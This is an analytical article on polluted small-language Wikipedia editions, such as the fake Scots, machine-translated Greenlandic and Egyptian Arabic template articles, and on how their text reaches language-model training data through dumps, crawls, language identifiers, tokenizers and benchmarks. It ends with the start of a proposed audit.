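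Statistical checks do no better, as Wikilangs' *Scots* (undated) illustrates. Wikilangs trained small language models and word representations on about 6.2 million words from the edition and published automatic quality measures. One measure tests Zipf's law, the pattern in most natural text that a word's frequency falls roughly in proportion to its rank. The Scots text fits it almost perfectly (R² = 0.993), which Wikilangs rates "excellent". But replacing every word in an English text with its own fixed respelling, such as "of" with *o* and "small" with *smaw*, would not change how well the text fits Zipf's law, because each new word would occur exactly as often as the old one. The words would also stay in the same order, so any test that depends only on how often words occur and which words follow which can distinguish text from random strings but cannot distinguish Scots from respelled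 English.

Authorship was the only clue that could be checked automatically. Once Ultach had identified the account, anyone could list its articles from the page histories. A developer who has only the plain text would need to get those histories from Scots Wikipedia or find Scots speakers to read a sample.

### What it did to language models

Rivero asked researchers about this in the week of the exposure. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said that people underestimate how much language technology depends on Wikipedia, and that such problems reduce the quality of what researchers can build for a community. Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University said that developers often also test models against Wikipedia text. This lets them find and fix faults in languages with good editions, while other languages fall further behind. A model that had learned the false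 Scots could even score well for reproducing it.

These warnings were not based on measurements, but there was reason to worry, since Google had already included Scots in multilingual BERT, a widely used model trained on Wikipedia. No later study, including work from 2025 and 2026, seems to have measured how much the articles harmed any model's Scots. The clean-up has made a fairly direct test possible. Researchers could train identical models on equal amounts of text from before and after the deletions, and ask Scots speakers to judge the output without knowing which model produced it.

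### Creole editions: understandable but wrong

Speakers have checked sentences from several Wikipedia editions in Creoles, languages that grew out of contact between speakers of different languages. Tatariya and colleagues cite this work as finding that speakers often could not understand the sentences, but the original paper describes something different.

*CreoleVal* (Lent, Tatariya and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia sentences to test whether a model can recognise how two names are related, such as a capital and its country. The researchers found 16 Creoles with some presence on Wikipedia, nine of which had a dump ready to use. Software grouped sentences built on the same pattern, and the researchers labelled the relation in each group and checked it against Wikidata. That left usable material in five languages. They then dropped Pitkern, spoken on Pitcairn Island, because its sentences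 did not match the published grammar. Speakers corrected the sentences in the other four languages, and each final set has 97 sentences.

| Edition | Speakers who checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bislama (Vanuatu) | 1 | Almost all understandable, many with errors in grammar or spelling, a few completely wrong |
| Chavacano (Philippines) | 2 | Clear in meaning, but "an approximation of Spanish" |
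| Jamaican Patois | 7 | Spelling and constructions that speakers do not use |
| Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea) | 2 | Correct, but only in the urban variety |

The Chavacano case is the closest to Scots. One original sentence was "Billie Eilish es un cantante", which is Spanish with the wrong gender on *un*. Chavacano takes much of its vocabulary from Spanish, but it puts the verb first, as Tagalog does. The speaker who checked the set wrote new sentences in real Chavacano, and the Jamaican speaker also had to start over.

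The sample is narrow, consisting of short, formulaic sentences chosen because they were easy to label. The paper does not count how many were wrong in each language or establish who wrote them, though Lent and colleagues suspect that machines generated some. Still, it suggests that asking speakers whether they would ever write a sentence that way is a better test than asking whether they understand it. Speakers would understand most of these sentences, as well as the Scots article on the Minotaur.

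A small edition in a language close to English need not have this problem. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024) reports interviews with two contributors to the Naija Wikipedia, both native speakers without linguistic training. They had worked on the edition since its trial stage, before it became a separate Wikipedia, and had tried to agree on a standard way of writing. They said they read the linguistic literature before they write and follow its recommended rules. Unlike the Scots editor, they already spoke the language and used the literature to decide how to write it. However, two volunteers' accounts of their own habits are weak evidence about a whole edition.

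## Machine-translated articles: Greenlandic, Inuktitut, Fulfulde and others

The editor who wrote much of the Scots edition apparently looked up words one at a time. With machine translation, an editor can produce a whole article in seconds, even in a language they have never studied. Wikipedia offers its editors a machine translation tool.

### How a translation becomes an article

Wikipedia editors have used a translation tool called Content Translation since 2015. An editor picks an article and a language to translate it into. The tool shows the original beside an empty page and fills in a machine translation of each paragraph the editor selects. The editor is supposed to correct this draft before publishing it as a new article, and the Wikimedia Foundation (2019) described the machine's output as something for editors to "review, edit, and improve". The foundation also reported that editors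 had translated nearly 400,000 articles with the tool by January 2019, when Google Translate was added as an option.

The tool sends each paragraph to one of several translation engines. Some, such as Google Translate, belong to outside companies, while another, MinT, runs on the Wikimedia Foundation's own servers. The Foundation's *Content translation/Machine Translation/MinT* lists the freely available models behind MinT, including Meta's NLLB-200, the OPUS models from Helsinki and IndicTrans2 for Indian languages. The Foundation's *MinT machine translation system* also lists Google's MADLAD-400. MinT covers over 200 languages. For more than 70 of them the tool had no other engine, so an editor who distrusts a draft cannot compare it with a second one. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add more machine translation services (tracking)*, availability and quality may vary by language,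 and some users without an engine for their language wrote add-ons that call Google's or Yandex's.

When an editor publishes through the tool, the software tags the edit *contenttranslation* and links the original article in the edit summary. Anyone with the page histories can list these articles and find the originals. The tag doesn't show how well the editor corrected the draft, but the tool estimates how much of the machine output remains unchanged and can warn the editor or block publication if the share is too high.

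Each community can tighten that limit, restrict who uses the tool, or switch off its machine translation. The English edition switched it off in 2016, and only lets accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits publish new articles through the tool. Wikipedia's page on the content translation tool cites administrators' discussions from July of that year. It also dates the view that unedited machine translation is "worse than nothing" to a guideline from December 2006. Slides from the University of Maryland describe a similar consensus across Wikimedia communities, but a small edition may have nobody to enforce it.

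The restrictions and the tag apply only inside the tool. If an editor pastes text from Google Translate or a chatbot into a new page, the page history looks the same as if the editor had typed it. A count of tagged articles, like the one that contributed to the 41.5% for Swahili, therefore misses these pages. Chatbots are a further problem because they can add to or reword an article as well as translate it.

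### Why translators fail in Greenlandic

Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, has about 57,000 speakers. It is *polysynthetic*, meaning that it builds long words out of many meaningful pieces, and a single word often does the work of an English sentence. The town of Qaqortoq in southern Greenland makes a simple example:

| Word | Pieces | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qaqortoq | the name alone | Qaqortoq |
| Qaqortormiu | Qaqortoq + *miu* ("inhabitant of") | a person from Qaqortoq |
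| Qaqortormiuuvoq | Qaqortoq + *miu* + *u* ("be") + *voq* ("he/she/it") | he or she is from Qaqortoq |
| Qaqortuuvoq | Qaqortoq + *u* + *voq* | it is Qaqortoq |

A translator that drops *miu* from the third word turns a statement about a person into one about a town. It also has to change the sounds correctly where the pieces join. Learn Greenlandic's *Lecture 5.1* explains that some pieces, such as *miu*, attach to the preceding consonant, while others delete it. The final *q* of Qaqortoq becomes *r* before *miu*, but before *u* it disappears and the preceding *o* becomes *u*. The name appears in three forms in four words, and a program that applied one rule to both pieces would produce words that don't exist.

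Greenlandic has at least 400 suffixes that modify a word's meaning, plus about 300 grammatical endings. With 400 suffixes, each stem has 160,000 possible combinations of two in a row and 64 million of three. Grammar and sense rule out most of these, but far more remain than any corpus contains, so a machine translator can't learn such words one by one. *Central Yup'ik and Machine Translation of Low-Resource Polysynthetic Languages* (2020), which covers a related Alaskan language, notes that a neural network can learn only a finite vocabulary and performs worse if that vocabulary is too large. In Yup'ik, the single word *pissuryullrunrituk* means "The two did not want to go hunting".

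The usual solution is to split words into frequent fragments, from which the translator assembles its output. But these fragments may not match the meaningful parts of words, especially when the sounds of those parts change from one word to the next. The translator can also join fragments into something that looks Greenlandic but has no meaning.

The shortage of translated training text makes this worse. Jones (2022), in *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data*, started from an OPUS model that translated Greenlandic into English. The model scored 27.75 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. However, the test sentences came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness texts that was also the source of the model's training data. When Jones gave the model sentences from ordinary Greenlandic websites, it produced gibberish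 that seemed to echo the Jehovah's Witness texts and had no apparent connection to the input.

Jones then tried to improve the model with sentences from 29 websites in Greenlandic and Danish. The search for matching sentences found 6,393 pairs, but many were not translations of each other, and the score fell to 14.67. Jones put little weight on the drop because the test was biased. For someone choosing a translator, the first score is more worrying than the drop, because it looks respectable even though the system failed on everyday text. These scores were for translation into English, whereas translating into Greenlandic requires the system to build the Greenlandic words itself.

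Inuktitut, a closely related language of Canada, poses the same difficulty. Uqausiit, a language resource for Inuktut (the collective name for the Canadian Inuit languages), gives the example *takujaqtulauqtara*, "I went to see him/her", and notes that no dictionary can list every word a speaker can produce. In *‘My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak’*, Williams asked two professional translators to try Google Translate's Inuktut when it appeared in October 2024. They found it helpful for simple sentences but not for complicated ones. It translated the English idiom about having one's hands tied as literally being tied with rope.

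*BYOL* (2026) found that OpenAI's language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 translated between Inuktitut and English far less accurately than dedicated translation systems, even with sample translations in the prompt. GPT-5 was the best of the three. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was over 50% lower in Inuktitut than in English. These models are now more than a year old and newer ones may well be better, but editors were using models like them when many of the articles below appeared.

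Word-building does not explain every failure. Hawaiian words change little from sentence to sentence, but machine translators still handle the language badly, presumably because they were trained on so little Hawaiian text.

### The Greenlandic edition

The Greenlandic Wikipedia opened in about 2003 and eventually had about 1,500 articles. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, took over its management in about 2021 and began by deleting almost everything. Jacob Judah reports this in MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025).

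People who did not speak Greenlandic had published virtually all of the articles. Wehr had noticed that more and more of them seemed to be machine-translated. They contained basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and sometimes random strings of letters. One article gave Canada's population as 41 instead of about 41 million, probably because the translator dropped the word "million".

Machine translation programs of the time could hardly have done better. ArcticToday's *A new Greenlandic translation program is ready to go live in 2021* reported that Greenland's language secretariat expected its own program to translate perhaps half of a text correctly. An adviser there said it would give people an idea of what they were reading but would not replace translators. Google Translate added Greenlandic only in 2024, according to Polar Journal. Anyone could then produce Greenlandic text for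 free without knowing the language.

Deleting the old articles did not solve the problem, because new ones kept arriving. On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, the volunteers who vet proposals to open and close editions, accepted a proposal to close this one. The decision, in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), gives several reasons:

- Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had barely grown in five years.
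- Most articles were short or unintelligible.
- Machine-generated text, first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools like Google Translate, had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language".
- The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete this text alone.
- People in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude to the project.

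The committee said any remaining content should move to the Incubator, the site where volunteers develop trial editions, so that a future community could use it.

The count of one or two Greenlanders probably comes from Wehr, since MIT Technology Review gives the same number as Wehr's speculation. It's an informed guess, not based on checking each account. But the decision rests mainly on the lack of a community, which nobody seems to have disputed. An edition with a few dozen fluent editors could have removed the same translations.

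Greenland has newspapers and a broadcaster that use Greenlandic, and nearly everyone can read, so the language had plenty of potential contributors. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the Greenlandic Wikipedia as one part of a wider inequality, in which even public authorities often issue legal documents in Danish. The newspapers show that model builders can find good text in a language even when its Wikipedia is bad. In a small project, Jones collected 93,093 Greenlandic sentences from websites, though web pages may also contain machine translation.

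### How much of other editions is machine-translated?

Judah also asked editors and speakers about other languages, and MIT Technology Review carried out an audit of its own. The results are not comparable with one another:

| Edition | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inuktitut | More than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contain machine-translated portions | The magazine's audit |
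| Fulfulde and Igbo | 40–60% of articles are uncorrected machine translations (range for four African languages) | Volunteer editors' judgement |
| Hawaiian | About 35% of the words on some pages are incomprehensible | A Hawaiian-language academic's judgement |

The Inuktitut figure comes closest to a count, but it leaves out the shortest pages and includes pages that are only partly translated. It therefore can't give the share of the edition's words that a machine wrote. The Hawaiian figure concerns words, but only on "some pages", which may be the worst ones. It also measures whether a reader can understand the text, and people can also write incomprehensible Hawaiian.

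Fulfulde is a language of farmers and herders across West Africa, and Igbo is one of Nigeria's largest languages. The range for their editions is based on the impressions of people who correct the articles. These people probably know the editions best, but they also see many of the bad pages, which could push their estimates up. They may also miss well-edited translations, which would push the estimates down. The figures are reason enough for a developer to expect that a large share of such an edition is unedited translation, but they are too rough for 50% to be used as a measurement.

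Abdulkadir Abdulkadir, an agricultural planner in northern Nigeria who edits the Fulfulde edition, had to correct an article on cowpeas, an important crop there, because much of it was illegible. Other errors are harder to notice because the text can still be grammatical. Google Translate gave the Fulfulde word for January as "June", and ChatGPT gave it as August or September. Both also confused "harvest" with words such as "fever". A farmer who followed an article with the wrong month could plant at the wrong time.

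Judah argues that such errors then return to machine translation systems through their training data, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Egyptian Arabic: a million articles from two accounts

The Egyptian Arabic edition may contain more machine translation than all of the editions above combined, although Arabic has much more text and many more translators than those languages. Wikipedia has separate editions in Standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) compared them using dumps from January 2024.

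| | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,226,784 | 1,621,745 | 9,659 |
| Articles of at least 50 words | 880,334 | 736,158 | 6,754 |
| Average words in those articles | 300 | 100 | 170 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 71.2 | 45.7 | 89.8 |

By these totals, 55% of the Egyptian articles have fewer than 50 words. The paper's text gives 46%, which is closer to the share with 50 or more. MTLD is the average number of words it takes for repetition to lower the ratio of different words to all words to 0.72. A simpler measure, the same ratio calculated over the whole corpus, gave the standard and Egyptian editions the same score. That ratio falls as a corpus grows, so the Egyptian corpus's smaller size hid its repetition.

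A few registered users created most of these articles with simple templates and Google Translate, without checking the output. The account HitomiAkane created 1,436,430 articles and Al-Dandoon created 113,468, which together make up 95.56% of the edition. In May 2020, Wikimedia's stewards, volunteers with authority over all its projects, removed both accounts' administrator powers because the accounts had abused them and mass-created articles without authorisation.

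Alshahrani and colleagues say that the users translated more than a million articles, but elsewhere they put the translated share at 42.72%, which would be only about 693,000, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The 95.56% figure is more reliable, but it is the share of articles that these two accounts created, so it gives only a rough upper limit on how many they translated.

These articles repeat the same phrases across the edition, as template articles do in Cebuano, and translation from English adds errors. The text may also be in standard Arabic rather than Egyptian, because Google Translate's Arabic was essentially standard Arabic. An Egyptian could read such an article easily, but a model trained on it would learn little about how Egyptians write their dialect.

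A filter for bot-created articles would have missed all the translations, because Wikipedia's records classify every article creator in the Egyptian edition as human. In the standard Arabic edition, by contrast, a single declared bot created 29% of the articles. Alshahrani and colleagues tried to detect the Egyptian translations with rules based on an article's creation date, its number of edits, and whether people or bots had created and edited it. The rules marked 11,126 articles from before the mass translation as human-written and 155,275 later ones as translated, but left 569,706 articles, 77% of the total, unlabelled.

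The researchers then trained classifiers on 10,000 articles from each labelled group, keeping a fifth of them for testing. Several classifiers reached 100% accuracy from the number of edits alone, but the rules that assigned the labels had also used the number of edits, so this accuracy partly reflects how the labels were made. Better evidence comes from the classifiers that used only numerical representations of the articles' words, which were 88.9% to 99.3% accurate, depending on the method.

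Even those figures may be optimistic, because all the "human-written" examples predate the mass translation and a classifier could succeed partly by detecting the subjects of older articles. It might then wrongly filter out new articles that Egyptians wrote by hand, which are the ones a developer most needs to keep. Before using the public version of the classifier, it would be sensible to have Egyptian readers check its labels on a sample of the unlabelled articles.

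### When the translation reads well

A person who knows Greenlandic could reject most of the old edition at a glance. Fluent mistranslations take much longer to find, and a 2026 case shows that they can get past paid reviewers. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays contributors monthly stipends to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors found false citations and unsupported statements in the translations.

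A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the page and found no mention of the family. Paragraphs added to an article on the French Senate election of 1879 cited an unrelated source. Other articles had swapped sources or new sentences with no source.

Lebleu found these examples by checking the first few translations on a list, rather than searching for bad ones. But 404 Media gives no count of articles checked or errors found, so we can't calculate an error rate from its report or tell how many of the more than 1,500 published articles OKA advertised have problems.

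The working conditions may have contributed to the errors. A job advertisement listed pay of $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, replied that it pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and requires translators to check their text against the cited sources. He acknowledged that errors occur and said some problem cases had involved unusually high output for the time spent. The editors chose to restrict translators who repeatedly fail such checks rather than ban the project.

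Even a fluent reader would miss such errors without the original article or the cited source. For simple facts, software can do part of the checking, even in a language the developer can't read. Comparing the numbers in each translation with those in its original would have caught the claim that Canada has 41 inhabitants, and comparing the two articles' lengths might flag paragraphs that a model added. To catch a footnote that cites a real book for something it doesn't contain, someone has to check the book.

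A model learns bad Greenlandic from nonsense words. Fluent text containing false claims may improve its grammar, but the model may also learn them. Whether a flawed translation is worth including in the training data therefore depends partly on what the model is for.

OKA's remedy was to have a second language model compare each finished translation with its original, in addition to the human review. Zimmermann said early results were promising but agreed that such a check can fail. The check also requires a model that handles both languages well. OKA could find one for English and French, but the models that *BYOL* tested would have done poorly at checking an Inuktitut article.

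## Tracing how Wikipedia text enters training data

A developer who leaves the Scots or Greenlandic Wikipedia dump out of a corpus may still train on its articles, because web crawls contain copies of them. Some of the software that sorts and cleans web text was itself trained on Wikipedia. Developers also use Wikipedia to choose a model's vocabulary, collect sentences paired with translations, and build tests, so each of these routes needs to be checked separately.

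### Dumps used directly

Dumps are the easiest route to check, because a corpus that includes one normally lists it. Many developers use a copy that someone else has cleaned. The *Wikipedia Monthly* project, for example, converts every edition's dump to plain text each month, and a developer can load any language with one line of code.

The documentation should give the edition, the cleaning program and, because the Scots, Swedish and Cebuano editions have changed so much, the date of the dump. The program matters because many articles contain instructions to insert text from elsewhere, such as a box with a town's population or a standard table of links for a region. Johnson and Lescak describe several programs, including a simple script that strips basic formatting codes. The program that Google used for BERT, an early language model, also carries out some of the instructions, which adds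 the inserted text to the corpus. Another process removes tables, lists and reference sections. Two corpora made from the same dump can therefore contain different amounts of repeated text.

*Wikipedia Monthly* keeps each article's title and web address with its text. A developer can use these to look up who created the article and whether the editor used Wikipedia's translation tool. If a corpus has only plain text, the developer must first match its documents to articles.

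### Multilingual BERT: choosing languages by size

Google trained multilingual BERT, released in 2018, on Wikipedia dumps, using every article in roughly the 100 largest editions. Hugging Face, which hosts the model for download, puts the final number at 104 languages in its description, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. The language tags there include Cebuano, Waray, Volapük and Scots.

Choosing Wikipedia editions by size favours those that bots have inflated. *DEPTH+* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews, 2023) ranks editions by the share of their articles that bots had created as of March 2023. Seven of its top ten are on multilingual BERT's list of languages: Cebuano (99.6%), Bishnupriya Manipuri (91%), Waray (90%), Malagasy (90%), Newar (88%), Tatar (86%) and Chechen (84%). These counts are more than four years newer than the model, so the shares in its training data may have been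 different.

The same rule excluded the Greenlandic, Inuktitut and Fulfulde editions because they were too small. Multilingual BERT was therefore trained on template articles and the American teenager's Scots articles, but not on the machine-translated Greenlandic articles.

Google also had to decide how often to show the model each language. Sampling in proportion to size would have left the small languages with almost nothing, while equal shares would have repeated a tiny edition thousands of times. The compromise was to raise each language's share of the text, P(L), to the power 0.7 and rescale the results to add up to 1:

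sampled share of L = P(L)^0.7 ÷ (sum of P^0.7 over all languages)

If English has 1,000 times as much text as another language, the program samples it only 1000^0.7 ≈ 126 times as often.

This smoothing reduces the advantage of an inflated edition but doesn't remove it. If 80% of an edition's text is duplicate, the raw edition is five times as large as the deduplicated one, and its weight before rescaling is 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 times as large.

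| | Raw edition | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 5 | 1 |
| Weight before rescaling | 3.1 | 1 |
| Weight per unit of text | 0.62 | 1 |

The last row shows that although the language as a whole gets about three times as much training, an article with no duplicates gets 38% less than it would in the deduplicated edition, because the language's share is also divided among all the copies. Other languages get slightly less too, since the shares must add up to 1.

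The 80% figure is illustrative. Tatariya and colleagues' near-duplicate filter removed 80% of the Cebuano edition, but that is a share of articles rather than text. Across all editions except English, the filter removed 28% of articles but only 8% of characters.

### Copies in web crawls

Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. The archive includes Wikipedia pages, so a corpus can contain a Wikipedia edition without naming it as a source. Developers can exclude Wikipedia, as OpenAI did from WebText, the web corpus behind GPT-2. Johnson and Lescak explain that OpenAI did this because Wikipedia already appeared in other datasets. GPT-3's training data then included the English edition as a separate source, so a corpus may still contain Wikipedia even when one part of it leaves Wikipedia out.

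The best-documented recent case is *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, with 20 terabytes of text in more than 1,000 languages, not including English. The snapshots run from summer 2013 to April 2024, and later repairs to a Wikipedia edition don't change them, so FineWeb2 may contain Scots articles that editors have since deleted and Greenlandic articles from before that edition closed.

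A developer can find most of the copies by searching the documents' web addresses for wikipedia.org. Searching for wikimedia.org as well would cover the Incubator, where the remaining Greenlandic text was supposed to go. For articles republished on other websites, searching for fixed template wording, such as *Nahimutang ni sa* ("it lies in") in Cebuano, should work better. FineWeb2 records how many near-duplicates each document had before deduplication, and a very high number in a small language is a good reason to look for a template.

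Crawled copies of Wikipedia don't keep the same proportions between languages as the dumps. Cebuano has the second-largest Wikipedia, yet it isn't among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2. Penedo and colleagues don't explain Cebuano's low rank, but they removed near-duplicates and documents of fewer than 50 words, and both steps should remove many template stubs. Adding the raw Cebuano dump to FineWeb2 would reintroduce them.

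### How much small-language text is Wikipedia?

FineWeb2 divides its text into 1,868 sets, one for each combination of language and script. In 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this high share mostly to the Bible. Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the documents in most languages, with some exceptions.

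The figure is also limited because it counts documents, so a chapter of the Bible and a one-paragraph stub could count equally. The researchers labelled only the most common websites by hand, so the true share may be higher. Many of the sets are tiny, and only 1,226 have more than 100 documents.

*Goldfish* (2024) trained separate small models for 350 languages on three merged collections of multilingual text, and dropped every language for which it had only Bible text. Each remaining language therefore has at least one other source, which for the smallest languages may well be Wikipedia.

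A stronger claim is that Wikipedia was the only easily found source of text for 27 languages. The number appears to come from *Crawling Under-Resourced Languages* (Körner, Helfer and colleagues, 2022), which reports on a website its authors run, where anyone can submit the addresses of pages in a little-documented language. Between 2016 and 2022, people made 202 submissions for 134 languages. Wikipedia was the only source they submitted for 27 of those languages, but the submissions aren't a survey of the web. Wikipedia's share was smaller where contributors put in more effort. People submitted 8,268 addresses for Tswana, a language of southern Africa, and Wikipedia supplied 12.7% of the resulting sentences, behind three Botswana publications. For Bengali it supplied 2.9%.

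The other claim is that Wikipedia made up more than half of the data used to train translation systems for some African languages. Studies that establish this are hard to find. It may be true of particular systems, but it can't be true of the field in general. *Neural Machine Translation for Extremely Low-Resource African Languages* (2020) reports that most machine translation studies of African languages had used JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness texts. The paper was about Bambara, a language of Mali, and found the Bambara Wikipedia of little or no use for training a translator. That edition had 667 articles at the time, many of them stubs.

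A developer should therefore calculate the share for the language in question, in words, and not borrow one of these figures.

### Language identification

Wikipedia can also affect a corpus that contains none of its articles, because most language identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained partly on its text. CCNet, a widely used set of tools for sorting Common Crawl, uses an identifier trained on Wikipedia. If a small-language edition contains English text, the identifier can learn to label English pages as that language.

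This seems to have happened with Dagbani, which has about a million speakers in Ghana and little presence online. Penedo and colleagues noticed that language identification for FineWeb2 had labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, nearly as much as the finished corpus has in Mandarin. Most of the text labeled Dagbani was English and German.

A second filter also failed to catch the mistake. It required each page to contain at least two *stopwords*, very common words such as "the", in the language the page was supposed to be in. But the researchers had compiled the stopwords by counting words in each Wikipedia edition, and the Dagbani list contained many English words, so the English pages passed. The researchers traced the English words to articles that editors had copied from the English edition to translate later, and to standard pages still in English.

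The researchers then cleaned the reference text by removing notes and references, articles in the wrong script, and articles that their language identifier classified as English with more than 70% confidence. With the new stopword list, the filter removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. The researchers suggest Wikipedia only as a possible explanation for the identifier's error, but the evidence about the stopwords is direct, because changing the Wikipedia text changed the filter's output.

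Even a very accurate identifier has trouble with rare languages. Imagine a million web pages, ten of them in Dagbani. An identifier that recognises 90% of Dagbani pages finds nine. If it wrongly labels just one in a thousand of the other pages as Dagbani, that adds about 1,000 more, and less than 1% of the "Dagbani" corpus is real. In general,

precision = x·r ÷ (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

where x is the language's true share of the pages, r is the share of its pages that the identifier recognises, and f is the share of other pages that it mislabels. An accuracy score from a test with equal numbers of pages in each language hides this problem.

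To check for mislabeled text, a developer can compare the size of a corpus with what is plausible for the language. FineWeb2 lists 3.4 gigabytes of Middle High German, which people stopped speaking around 1500, and only 3.1 gigabytes of Swahili. Much of the text labeled Middle High German is presumably something else. Penedo and colleagues also compiled words that are common in one language and rare in all others, and counted the documents that contained none of them. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test. However, the word lists came from the same collection that had trained the language identifier, so if that collection contained false Scots, web pages in false Scots would pass both the identifier and the word test. A speaker of the language would notice the problem quickly by reading the word list and a few dozen random documents.

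### Quality filters and tokenizers

After sorting web pages by language, developers try to filter them for quality, which some judge by similarity to Wikipedia. CCNet trains a small language model on a Wikipedia edition and scores web pages by how well the model predicts them. This is reasonable for English, but with the Cebuano edition as the reference, a page listing lake coordinates would score well and a lively blog post would score badly.

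Penedo and colleagues use Wikipedia less directly, to help set cut-offs for filters that measure simple features of a page, such as average word length or the share of lines that end without punctuation. Each filter needs a cut-off for every language, and for one group of filters they chose the value that would remove 10% of the Wikipedia articles in that language. In an edition where bots wrote 99% of the articles, all the handwritten ones could fall within that 10%, and the filter would then also remove web pages that resemble them.

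Penedo and colleagues trained 207 models to compare ways of setting the filter's cut-offs. They used nine languages, including French, Hindi and Swahili, but none of these has a Wikipedia edition as dominated by bots as the Cebuano or Waray edition. A developer working on a language like Cebuano or Waray could run the filter on text known to be good, such as a newspaper, and see how much it discards.

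Wikipedia also influences *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into the units a model reads. They keep frequent words whole and split rare ones into several fragments, which take longer to process. Google chose multilingual BERT's 110,000 units from the same smoothed mix of editions it used for training, so template articles could also affect the vocabulary. Omar's *Wikilangs* offers tokenizers trained on Wikipedia text for more than 340 languages. A tokenizer trained on raw Cebuano Wikipedia text would probably keep *lalawigan* ("province") whole and might split words people use every day at home.

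A developer can measure how finely a tokenizer splits text by the average number of units per word. Penedo and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 used 10.1 units per Telugu word, while Google's Gemma tokenizer used 3.5. Wikipedia text allows a fair comparison of tokenizers made for many languages, but a tokenizer trained on a small edition has an unfair advantage on text from that edition. Repeating the measurement on newspaper text or transcribed speech would reveal this advantage. The check is worth doing before adapting an existing model, because replacing its tokenizer later usually requires further training.

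### Mined translations: WikiMatrix

WikiMatrix is a collection of sentence pairs for training translation systems. A program found the pairs by comparing Wikipedia's language editions. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning regardless of language, then pairs sentences whose numbers are close.

Closeness of meaning is a poor way to match sentences from template articles. Two sentences about different villages may differ only in a name and a population figure, so the program can wrongly pair them. Machine-translated articles follow their originals sentence by sentence, so they tend to produce closer matches than independently written articles. The collection may therefore contain too much output from older translation software, and the next system trained on it may learn that software's mistakes.

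Tatariya and colleagues note that researchers who audited WikiMatrix found wrong and outdated language labels among its 86 languages. Johnson and Lescak attribute the dataset's errors partly to its automatic matching and partly to how Wikipedia divides languages into editions. They also repeat the auditors' warning about "representation washing", in which a dataset seems to cover a language but contains hardly any usable text in that language.

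Anyone using these pairs should have a bilingual speaker read a random sample from the relevant language. It also helps to look up the sentences in the dumps to see how many come from articles that editors made with the translation tool. A pair from such an article may still be correct, but it isn't independent evidence of how people translate.

### Tests built from Wikipedia: WikiAnn

Some tests for language models are also built from Wikipedia, which can make a model trained on poor articles seem better than it is. WikiAnn tests whether a model can find the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. Its makers labelled the names automatically from links in Wikipedia articles. Tatariya and colleagues cite work that found faults in WikiAnn's data for less-resourced languages, similar to those in WikiMatrix.

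A test sentence might come from a Cebuano template, such as *Lanaw ang Pine Lake sa Kanada* ("Pine Lake is a lake in Canada"). A model that has seen the template thousands of times has learned that one place name comes after *ang* and another after *sa*. It can score perfectly even if it can't find names in a news report. Cleaning the training data could lower its score, and the developer might wrongly conclude that cleaning had made the model worse.

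Some evidence from English suggests that models score higher when their training and test text share a source. Tatariya and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models trained on 745 gigabytes of cleaned web text only slightly outperformed models trained on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia. Many of the test questions came from Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues suggest that the type of text mattered more than the amount. The experiment did not involve polluted text, so it doesn't show how much a template could raise a score in Cebuano.

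One way to find out is to group the test sentences by pattern and report the score separately for sentences that fit a template. Removing exact copies of test sentences from the training data won't be enough, because sentences made from the same template may differ only in the name of a lake.

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

All of these checks require some documentation or access to the data. Meta provided useful documentation for its first LLaMA model. Alshahrani and colleagues report that the model was trained on Wikipedia text from June to August 2022 in 20 languages, and that this text made up 4.5% of the training data. But developers still can't tell from these details whether the web crawl added more Wikipedia text.

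OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose which Wikipedia editions they used to train their leading models, the dates of the copies, how they filtered them, or how often they repeated the small ones. They also generally don't disclose which language identifiers and quality filters they used to select web text. The Wikimedia Foundation's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and others show that these companies want its data, but not how they use each edition.

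Researchers can test a closed model for traces of a Wikipedia edition by turning off web search, giving the model the first half of a template sentence about an obscure lake, and checking whether it continues with the exact wording. If the model did so for many lakes, that would be good evidence that it had trained on the template, but would not show whether the text came from a dump, a crawl or a copy on another site. A failure would prove little, because a model can learn from text without being able to recite it.

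## Measuring how much of an edition is affected

Once a developer knows which copies of an edition are in a corpus, they can use a seven-step audit to estimate how much of the text is polluted. The first six steps need only the dump and the page histories, so someone who can't read the language can run them. The last step needs people who speak the language, and doing it last saves them from checking pages a program could have found.

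An audit should mark suspect articles, not delete them, and give each result in words as well as in articles.

### Who created the articles

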